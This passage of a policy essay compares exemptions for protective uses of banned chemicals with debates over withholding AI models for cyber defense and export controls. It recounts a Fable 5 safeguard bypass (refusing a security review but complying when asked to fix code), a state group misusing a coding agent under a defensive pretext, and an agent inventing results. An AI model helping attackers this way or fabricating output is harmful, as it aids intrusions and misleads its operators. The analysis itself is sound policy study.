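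The court sent the rule back, partly because EPA had compared only a world with no further regulation under the law with a world without new asbestos. The law at that time required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, but EPA had not calculated what stricter workplace rules or other measures short of a ban would achieve.

The agency had also refused to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. It argued that it shouldn't have to measure the risk of every replacement before acting against a serious, well-understood danger. The judges replied that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it.

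Brakes were the most important example, since they and similar products accounted for nearly three-fourths of the deaths that EPA hoped to prevent. The court called the brake ban the best-supported part of the rule. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disk brakes, and the court found a ban for new vehicles reasonable in principle. Older cars were the difficulty, because engineers had designed their brake systems around asbestos. In a study commissioned by EPA, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers warned that asbestos-free replacement parts might be less safe. EPA answered that the highway safety agency would soon regulate such brakes, but the court pointed out that regulation would not solve the problem if it was technical.

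EPA expected the ban on these products to save about 102 lives over 13 years, or about eight a year. About 45,000 Americans died on the roads each year at the time, so if worse brakes had increased that number by one in 5,000, the roughly nine additional deaths would have canceled the gain. EPA's figure understates the benefit because it omits lives saved after 2000 and gives less weight to those saved later in the period, and no one had shown that the new brakes would cause more crashes. But when a ban affects something that protects millions of people every day, even a tiny loss of protection is worth checking for.

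The ban on asbestos-cement water pipes had a weaker basis. It would have saved about three lives over the same period, at $43 million to $76 million each. The likely substitutes were iron pipe and PVC, a plastic made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as dangerous to an individual as making asbestos pipe. The ban could therefore have moved the cancer risk from one group of workers to another, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer. The court cited an estimate that PVC plants caused up to 20 cancer deaths a year. Comparing that figure with the lives the ban would have saved is unfair to EPA, because only the additional PVC made to replace asbestos pipe should count and because, according to the same estimate, strict controls could reduce the 20 deaths to one.

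EPA also argued that if no good substitute appeared in time, a company could apply for a waiver and things would continue as before. This argument is common in debates about exemptions. The judges rejected it because the company would have to prove its need, and EPA had said it would grant waivers only in "very limited circumstances". The possibility of a waiver that was hard to get did not excuse EPA from doing the analysis before a ban.

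The court did not require EPA to find and test every possible substitute. The duty began once someone presented credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous. This division of labor is workable, though it gives manufacturers of a banned product a reason to pay for alarming studies of substitutes.

Opinions of the ruling differ. Nakayama (1992) praised it as an example of how judges can prevent wasteful regulation. Rothschild (2024), in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter after EPA's defeat. The ruling left in place mainly the 1989 rule's ban on new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Carmakers moved away from asbestos brakes anyway, and deaths per mile driven continued to fall, although many other improvements made driving safer.

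Rothschild's complaint is strongest against the requirement to analyze every less burdensome measure first, which made any ban very hard to justify. Assessing whether a substitute is dangerous is a much smaller task, and an agency can do it without analyzing all those measures.

### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress separated these two demands when it amended TSCA in 2016, removing the words "least burdensome" but keeping a duty to consider substitutes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. If it does, EPA must regulate it, and the agency considers the chemical's benefits and the rule's effects only at that stage.

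When a rule would prohibit a use or in effect prevent it, Section 6(c) also requires EPA to consider, as far as practicable, whether a feasible alternative that is better for health or the environment will be available when the restriction takes effect. An equally toxic replacement would not qualify, nor would one that becomes available five years after the restriction begins.

The same section addresses the problem of old cars by exempting replacement parts for complex products designed before a rule appeared, unless the parts contribute significantly to the risk. Asbestos brakes might not have qualified, because mechanics breathe the dust, but EPA would have had to find that the brakes contributed significantly to the risk.

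Section 6(g) allows exemptions for particular uses on any of three grounds:

- The use is critical or essential, and no feasible safer alternative is available.
- Compliance would significantly disrupt the national economy, national security or critical infrastructure.
- The use provides a substantial benefit to health, the environment or public safety compared with the available alternatives.

The last of these comes closest to a general rule for protective uses. EPA must publish its analysis of why an exemption is necessary and set a time limit, which it can extend if it publicly justifies doing so. It must also impose conditions, such as keeping records and monitoring exposure, where these are necessary to protect health and the environment.

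### Exemptions in force and safeguards on hold

EPA used section 6(g) in its December 2024 rule on trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that causes cancer and damages the nervous system. The rule prohibits all uses of TCE, most of them within a year, but gives some users more time. Companies can continue using it to make the separators inside lead-acid batteries, for example, if they limit their workers' exposure.

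NASA can also use TCE in an emergency if it has no feasible safer alternative at the time. Federal regulations (eCFR) define such an emergency as a sudden, serious situation that requires action within 15 days to protect people, property, the environment or a NASA mission.

Thirteen lawsuits followed, and the courts combined them into one case. Battery-separator manufacturers challenged the workplace conditions. EPA has postponed the conditions on the exemptions several times. In November 2025 it moved them to February 2026, according to its *Update on the Status of TSCA Risk Management Rule for TCE* (2025). BEST Magazine's *US EPA delays TCE ban* gives the next date as May 18, 2026. On May 5 EPA postponed them until the litigation ends. The conditions were supposed to justify the exemptions, but facilities using TCE under an exemption don't yet have to meet them, as J. J. Keller's *EPA postpones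 compliance for TCE uses with TSCA Section 6(g) exemptions* (2026) explains.

On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down a second rule entirely. EPA had issued the rule in May 2024, banning 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, another solvent, and allowing the other 13 under strict controls. The court held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use it restricts, instead of making one finding for the whole chemical, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The court also faulted the agency for assuming without good evidence that workers wear no protective equipment.

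In an earlier use-by-use evaluation, in 2020, EPA found unreasonable risks to health in 47 of the 53 uses and none in the other six, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects on how EPA applies TSCA. EPA is also rewriting its 2024 restrictions on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and plans to finish in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026).

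Making a separate finding for each use protects harmless and protective uses from a ban prompted by a different use. But these findings take time, and the dangerous uses continue in the meantime. The delay would be a serious problem for AI, because a general-purpose model has far more than 53 uses and many of them appear only after its release.

### Keeping halon for fires

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, deals with a protective use differently. Halons are gases that put out fires without soaking or corroding equipment, so aircraft, military vehicles and computer rooms relied on them. They also deplete the ozone layer. Under the treaty, developed countries stopped producing halons for most purposes at the end of 1993, and developing countries followed in 2010.

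The treaty allowed continued use of existing halon. Companies removed it from computer rooms, where other systems worked, and recycled it for aircraft, where replacing it was much harder. Limiting use to the existing supply caps the total damage without requiring an official to judge every request. It also makes halon scarcer over time, which gives users a reason to look for substitutes.

But the reserve also made delay easier. Three decades later, airlines still depend on halon to protect engines and cargo holds, and the supply could start to run out in the 2030s. The approach would not work for published AI weights, because people can copy them without limit.

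The U.S. Code's *Phase-out of production and consumption of class I substances* sets out US law's own exceptions to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, including some for medical devices and aviation safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), a medical device qualifies only if no safe and effective alternative exists and the head of the FDA, after consulting EPA, finds the device essential. Involving a health agency reduces the risk that an environmental regulator will overlook patients' needs.

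Asthma inhalers had this protection until substitutes with a different propellant became available. The United States ended sales of the old albuterol inhalers, the most common kind, after 2008. The new ones worked but were patented and had no generic competitors. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that privately insured patients' average payment for a prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, although use fell only slightly. A safe and effective substitute can therefore still leave some patients worse off.

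### What makes an exemption work

These laws differ in who must show that an exemption is necessary and in how long the exemption lasts. The table adds two examples. PCBs are toxic insulating oils that TSCA has banned since the 1970s, with a few exceptions. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that the Montreal Protocol phased out except for critical uses and for treating traded goods against pests.

| Exemption | Who must show the need | How long it lasts | Reporting and review |
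|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use of a pesticide | A state or federal agency | Usually up to a year | The agency reports on the use and can reapply |
| DDT against disease | The country that registers | No fixed end | Countries report every three years, and treaty members review the continuing need |
| PCBs | The person who petitions EPA | At most a year | EPA sets the terms, and the petitioner must have tried to develop a substitute |
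| TSCA section 6(g) | EPA, often after users ask | EPA decides case by case | EPA can require records, monitoring and reports |
| Critical use of methyl bromide | Users, through their government | Usually a year at a time | Experts advise treaty members on each request |

Requiring users to prove their need discourages weak claims, but it favors organizations with lawyers. NASA and battery manufacturers can explain their problems to EPA much more easily than a small workshop. The DDT and emergency pesticide systems partly avoid this because a government applies on behalf of many people. Villages whose houses are sprayed with DDT, for example, don't have to contact the Stockholm Convention's secretariat themselves. A health department could similarly request access to an AI model for all the small clinics in its area.

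Time limits on exemptions work only if regulators reconsider the exemption at each renewal. Emergency exemptions for pesticides expire, yet some states renewed theirs for years. By contrast, the United States obtained critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption in 2005, but only about 1% by 2016. Applicants had to show that they were looking for alternatives, and other countries examined the totals each year. The separate exemption for treating traded goods has no end date or quantity limit, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tons of methyl bromide a year under it.

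Reporting can come after the event when speed is essential. The methylene chloride rule let NASA act first in an emergency and required it to notify EPA within 15 working days. J. J. Keller's *751 115 exemptions* shows that the notice had to explain why no safer alternative would have worked. This lets a user respond at once and still gives the regulator a record it can use to check whether the same emergency keeps happening. For continuing uses, the delays in the TCE rule suggest tying permission to safeguards, so that a user can't keep the permission while a court or agency suspends the safeguards. That would press manufacturers to settle disputes quickly, but it could also interrupt an important use because of a lawsuit the user did not bring.

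Substitutes need review too, because some turn out to be as harmful as what they replaced, a problem specialists call regrettable substitution. Methyl bromide was one of the fumigants that replaced ethylene dibromide, and years later countries restricted it for damaging the ozone layer. Some of the gases that replaced halon in computer rooms strongly warm the climate. In the 1990s, manufacturers of brake-cleaning sprays replaced chlorinated solvents with mixtures that contained hexane, and several California mechanics developed nerve damage. Hexane was already well known to harm nerves, so a comparison before the switch could have prevented those injuries. KwaZulu-Natal's pyrethroids passed such a comparison in 1996, and only repeated tests on local mosquitoes could have revealed that the insecticides were becoming less effective.

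## How much cyber defense depends on the strongest models

When a developer withholds an AI model, defenders look for a substitute, as South Africa's malaria programs did when they gave up DDT. Attackers look for substitutes too. Each side loses only the difference between what it could do with the withheld model and what it can do with the models it can still get. Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case so far because Anthropic gave it to selected defenders and has published some of their results.

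### What the model found

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

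The Firefox comparison is the most direct evidence that a stronger model helps defenders, since the same company searched the same browser. But Anthropic didn't state in its update how much effort went into each search, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model. The total of 10,000 is harder to judge because most of the details stay private until users have had time to install fixes.

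Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical.

The software's maintainers rated fewer of the findings as severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

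### Why repairs fell behind

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Finding flaws had become quick, but people still had to reproduce each one, judge how dangerous it was, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then had to design and release a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

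Anthropic gave two further reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. If timing had been the main reason, most of the reported flaws should have had patches by the fall.

Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings, of all severities, on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its first figures on a security mailing list, which makes a comparison possible:

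| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports and patched about 23 flaws each week. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Some of those will be false alarms that don't need a patch, but maintainers still have to spend time identifying them.

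Anthropic couldn't keep up either. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own projects. Maintainers get results sooner but have to check them themselves.

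Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general release. A company can assign paid engineers, decide which findings matter and change its code without waiting for an outsider's report, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers, who must first check whether a stranger's report is correct. Anthropic didn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so they may have been easier to fix than the open-source ones.

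### Doubts about the figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence for this.

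Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly makes up for this secrecy by keeping a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each listed finding, so that outsiders can later check the details against the fingerprint. But by November the ledger covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk, which may explain part of the gap. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

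The figures on false alarms also differ. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as valid. But of 34 reports Anthropic sent to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting a decision. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The 94.2% comes from security firms and includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix, so it overstates how many findings are useful to a maintainer.

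It is doubtful that Schneier's claim about other models was true in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. But by the end of that month, AISI had found that another developer's model did about as well on expert-level cyber tasks. These tests mainly measured attack skills, so they don't show which model is better at finding flaws for defenders.

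### What defenders lose

Most volunteer projects probably lost little in 2026 by not having direct access to Mythos Preview, because they already had more reports than they could handle. The model might have helped them check reports and draft patches. But Anthropic had full access to the model and still couldn't check its own findings fast enough, so access alone would not have removed the bottleneck.

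Even with the backlog, one serious discovery can be worth more than hundreds of minor ones. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that could have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The developers have since patched it.

Withholding a stronger model hurts a company more if it can repair its code quickly but isn't a partner. If Mozilla had been left out and had searched Firefox 150 with the older model, it might have found about 25 flaws instead of 271, judging by its earlier results. Attackers with a stronger model could then have looked for the rest.

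Many defenses worked well before Mythos Preview existed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for developers to fix it. Until then only attackers had known about it. They also cite a 2024 IBM study in which organizations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organizations probably also spent more on other security measures, so AI may not account for all the savings, but whatever it contributed did not depend on a 2026 model.

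The repair bottleneck reduces what defenders lose when a developer withholds a model, and it also makes an early release more dangerous. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in May, attackers could have used it to find some of the flaws that maintainers had not yet repaired.

### What attackers can get instead

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the leading closed US models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) One test measured how far a model could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The most serious outcome was complete control over what the target runs, which K3 reached in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest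 closed models reached in 20 on average.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading closed models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

In July, then, attackers could not download anything as strong as the best closed models. But the institutes had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore have been more useful to a criminal whose requests a closed model would block. No one was defending the simulated network, so K3's one success doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

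AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, found that the best open-weight models it tested trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A full-length attempt at the simulated network also cost less, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained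 with the cyber-related material.

Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills double the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so attackers gained far more from three months of progress than they lost from the cuts. They could also switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which solved 85.7%. The cuts therefore left an attacker who chose the best of these open models only 4.8 points worse off.

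The cuts may also have hurt defenders. Moonshot points out that open-weight models help organizations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. Its test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so the score doesn't show how much the cuts weakened the ability to find flaws, which defenders need most.

Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro was strong at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with better security. The two models performed about equally well, although neither completed the hardest network.

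Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of roughly seven months, from its launch on April 7 to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. When attackers gained this comparable model, maintainers had patched only 629 of the about 6,000 flaws that reviewers had confirmed in open-source software. K3.1 Pro may be worse at finding flaws than at attacking simulated networks, in which case the head start is not quite over.

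### The system around the model

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* questions whether model strength is the right thing to restrict. A model usually works inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, divides up the task and checks the results. The paper cites a study of 89 computing tasks in which the same model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the harness. In the same study, an open-weight model with an automatically improved harness found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, two of them critical. The search took a week on 192 graphics processors, which an intelligence service could afford much more easily than a lone criminal.

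Someone with a better harness may therefore get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. The paper concedes that this is the best argument for withholding a model, because the developer can't know how dangerous it will be when others use it. It also accepts that restrictions give defenders time, though mainly against particular attacks on particular products, since rival models soon acquire the same general abilities.

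Another objection is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good harness, so a restriction still stops them. The paper replies that policymakers worry mainly about state-backed groups and organized criminals, who have the skill, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it. The second point is stronger because less skilled criminals also matter, especially to schools and small hospitals that cannot stop even simple attacks. The paper concludes that restricting frontier models is necessary but not sufficient.

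Defenders can benefit from better harnesses too. Anthropic and its partners had developed a harness and instructions for Mythos Preview, and in May Anthropic offered them to qualifying customers for use with its public models. When a developer withholds a stronger model, a security team can recover part of what it loses by using a weaker model with good tools.

### The case for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks withholding models does more harm than good. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he recommends making the best closed models widely available while developers monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse. Some of his premises are better supported than others.

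Saxe points out that defenders already have advantages. They outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Mozilla's repairs show how well this can work. But Saxe says the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast, and in open-source software, finding many flaws has not led to fast repairs.

Defenders may also have more to gain from AI than attackers do. Saxe argues that AI adds little to a skilled team's abilities because such a team can already break into any organization it wants, as companies learn when they hire penetration testers. That is plausible, although AI could still let skilled attackers target more organizations at once. The argument does not apply to unskilled attackers, who have more to gain from a strong model than skilled ones do.

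The next premise is that attackers have been slow to change. AI that writes convincing scam messages has existed for years without transforming crime, and Saxe reads reports from Google, Microsoft and others as showing that AI mostly improves existing methods. VulnCheck's data are consistent with this, since it knows of only two flaws that attackers have exploited among 442 published ones it credits Anthropic with finding. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time.

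In at least one serious counterexample, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations in 2025, and the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the operators had to check the AI's output because it sometimes invented results. Later models are more capable, so attackers' past difficulties are a weak guide to what they can do now.

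Saxe also argues that restrictions on closed models achieve little because attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models that are only a few months behind. AISI's measurements support the claim about the lag. But those few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair software, as Glasswing's partners did.

The Chinese group used a closed model by pretending to do defensive testing, even though attackers supposedly avoid such models because developers monitor them. Anthropic's detection of the campaign supports Saxe's view that monitoring works, but it came only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

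Saxe would go further and have American companies publish stronger open-weight models, even though no one can monitor how people use them. Otherwise, organizations in democracies might come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Saxe believes this danger far outweighs the help that attackers would get, but doesn't estimate the size of either. Saxe also thinks trying to stop these abilities from spreading is futile, because it would take close cooperation between the United States and China. Moonshot's cuts are a small exception, because a Chinese company limited its own model without any such agreement.

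### The case for holding back

Anthropic agrees with Saxe that similar models will spread and that defenders can end up with the advantage. In May, it defended withholding Mythos Preview by arguing that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Releasing it without them, Anthropic argued, would soon make it far cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. It also argued that giving the model first to organizations whose software others rely on would protect the most people in the meantime.

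There is good evidence that attacks are getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 with the best public models of early 2026. None of the models completed the attack, but the best one got nearly six times as far as its counterpart from eighteen months earlier. Because this was a simulation, the result is better evidence of what criminals could try than of how often they would succeed.

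The evidence on safeguards is mixed. In June someone found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which reportedly led to the government order that took the model offline. CAISI's researchers then tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". If safeguards work that well, the case for withholding models is weaker, and Anthropic had always said it would release similar models once it had adequate protection. Its position would then be close to Saxe's for closed models. They would still disagree, mainly about how reliable safeguards and monitoring must be before a release, particularly against less skilled attackers who have few other options.

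Anthropic also has a commercial interest in calling a model too dangerous to release, since doing so advertises it. Schneier described Glasswing as "a fantastic PR move". This commercial interest is a reason to want better data, but Mozilla still made the 271 repairs.

### When repairs cause failures

Faster repair is also risky, because a hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. The update was meant to help the software recognize new attack methods, and CrowdStrike had released it without first trying it on a small group of customers.

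That update did not fix a flaw that AI had found, and a single failure doesn't show how often faster patching breaks things. But if a stronger model leads organizations to install more patches in less time, an estimate of the benefit should subtract the harm from faulty patches.

In May, Anthropic advised organizations to spend less time testing and installing patches. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, but a patch for a minor flaw in an air traffic system can wait until it is fully tested. Accurate severity ratings would help organizations tell which patches are urgent. Claude rates far more flaws as serious than maintainers do, so an organization that relied on Claude's ratings alone would rush many patches that could safely have waited.

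## Export controls on encryption, hacking tools and AI models

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the company chose which defenders could use it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take over that choice for two newer Anthropic models. Export controls require sellers to get a license before giving certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The target risk is that hostile governments or criminals abroad will misuse them. The countervailing risk is that people who need them for protection, sometimes including people at home, will lose access. US officials had already faced this problem with encryption and hacking tools.

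### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Web browsers use it to protect passwords and card numbers. In the 1990s, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the US government put strong encryption in the same legal category as weapons. It let Americans use strong encryption at home but limited its sale abroad, so that adversaries could not use it to hide their messages.

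Companies complied by making two versions of their software. The American version of Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys, while the "export-grade" version used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decoded a message this way in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Many Americans also ended up with the weak version because it was easier to download.

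The government made exceptions for some protective uses. From 1997, exported browsers could switch to strong encryption when they connected to an approved bank, identified by a special certificate. In 1998 the government added similar exceptions for insurers, health organizations and online merchants in selected countries. Most other users abroad had to wait until January 2000, when new rules let companies export ordinary consumer software with strong encryption after a single review.

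Weak encryption remained in existing software after the rules changed, and many websites kept supporting it so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw, known as FREAK, that could be used to downgrade some modern connections to export-grade strength. A University of Michigan team found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys, as did 9.6% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular and the National Security Agency's public website. In May another team disclosed a related flaw, Logjam, which affected 8.4% of encrypted sites in the top million.

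These figures measure how many sites and users were exposed to attack, not how many had data stolen. FREAK endangered only visitors whose browsers had a matching flaw, as Apple's Safari did, and no public evidence at the time showed that criminals had used FREAK. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, goes further than this evidence when she blames the 1990s controls for "a wildfire of global exploitation" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Still, the weakness outlasted the rule by fifteen years and affected Americans whom the rule was supposed to protect.

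### Intrusion software

Hacking tools are more clearly dual-use than encryption. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. It defined intrusion software as code that evades a device's monitoring or defenses to take or change data or to run instructions from an outside source.

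Controlling intrusion software directly would have stopped researchers from sharing malware samples. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement instead controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. But researchers share much the same knowledge when they find a flaw in a foreign product and show its maker how an attacker could exploit it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the controls implicitly extended to software flaws and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

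The Arrangement is not binding, so each member writes its own rules. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to require a license for sending the listed items to any country except Canada. Explaining a flaw to a foreign colleague in an American office could also have counted as an export. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that its draft was "overbroad, vague" and would damage American cyber-defense companies and researchers. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Attackers could have continued using a flaw while each application was being processed.

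The United States never put the draft into force, so most of the harm to American defenders remained a prediction. But at least one protective activity did stop abroad. In 2015, HP called off a contest in Tokyo in which researchers demonstrated flaws in mobile phones so that manufacturers could fix them. The company cited the difficulty of getting licenses in countries that had adopted the controls.

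The US government dropped its draft and asked the other members to change the list. Moussouris, who served on the American expert group, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the renegotiation took years. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technical knowledge. The exemption applies only when someone shares information to resolve a flaw or incident and sends it to someone responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair.

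This exemption is the closest precedent for protecting defensive use in a control on a dual-use technology. A researcher who meets the definition doesn't need permission, unlike a company seeking an exemption for a banned chemical. But the exemption covers knowledge but not the listed software, so it did little for companies that sell penetration-testing tools.

The United States closed part of that gap with a license exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports", which took effect in March 2022. It lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without a license, but generally not to the governments of countries such as China and Russia. Private buyers in those two countries qualify only in certain cases, such as when they are banks, insurers or hospitals, or when the exchange is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters also can't use the exception if they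 have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

The favored buyers are much the same groups that received strong encryption in 1998. American researchers did not get a settled rule until more than eight years after the original controls. Meanwhile, the spyware trade continued, partly because important sellers such as Israel's NSO Group worked outside the Arrangement.

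### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing, while Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general release. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

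The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company's chief executive had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If anyone could bypass the safeguards and get the full abilities of Mythos 5, foreign intelligence services would have had good reason to try. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this concern had a factual basis but finds no precedent for using it to justify a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

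Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had shown the Amazon paper to Moussouris, who describes the experiment in similar terms. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks a model that couldn't do it would be worse at repairing software.

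Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but outsiders with the Amazon paper could repeat the comparison on the other models. The comparison shows how much harm the restriction prevented, which matters most for total risk. If attackers could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, blocking this bypass prevented almost no harm. The comparison doesn't rule out a broader bypass that would have unlocked stronger abilities. Testers had not found one, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually.

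If the government feared an immediate attack, it could reasonably have acted first and checked afterward. But the check did not need to take long. Anthropic had confirmed by the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described, yet the models stayed offline for another two and a half weeks.

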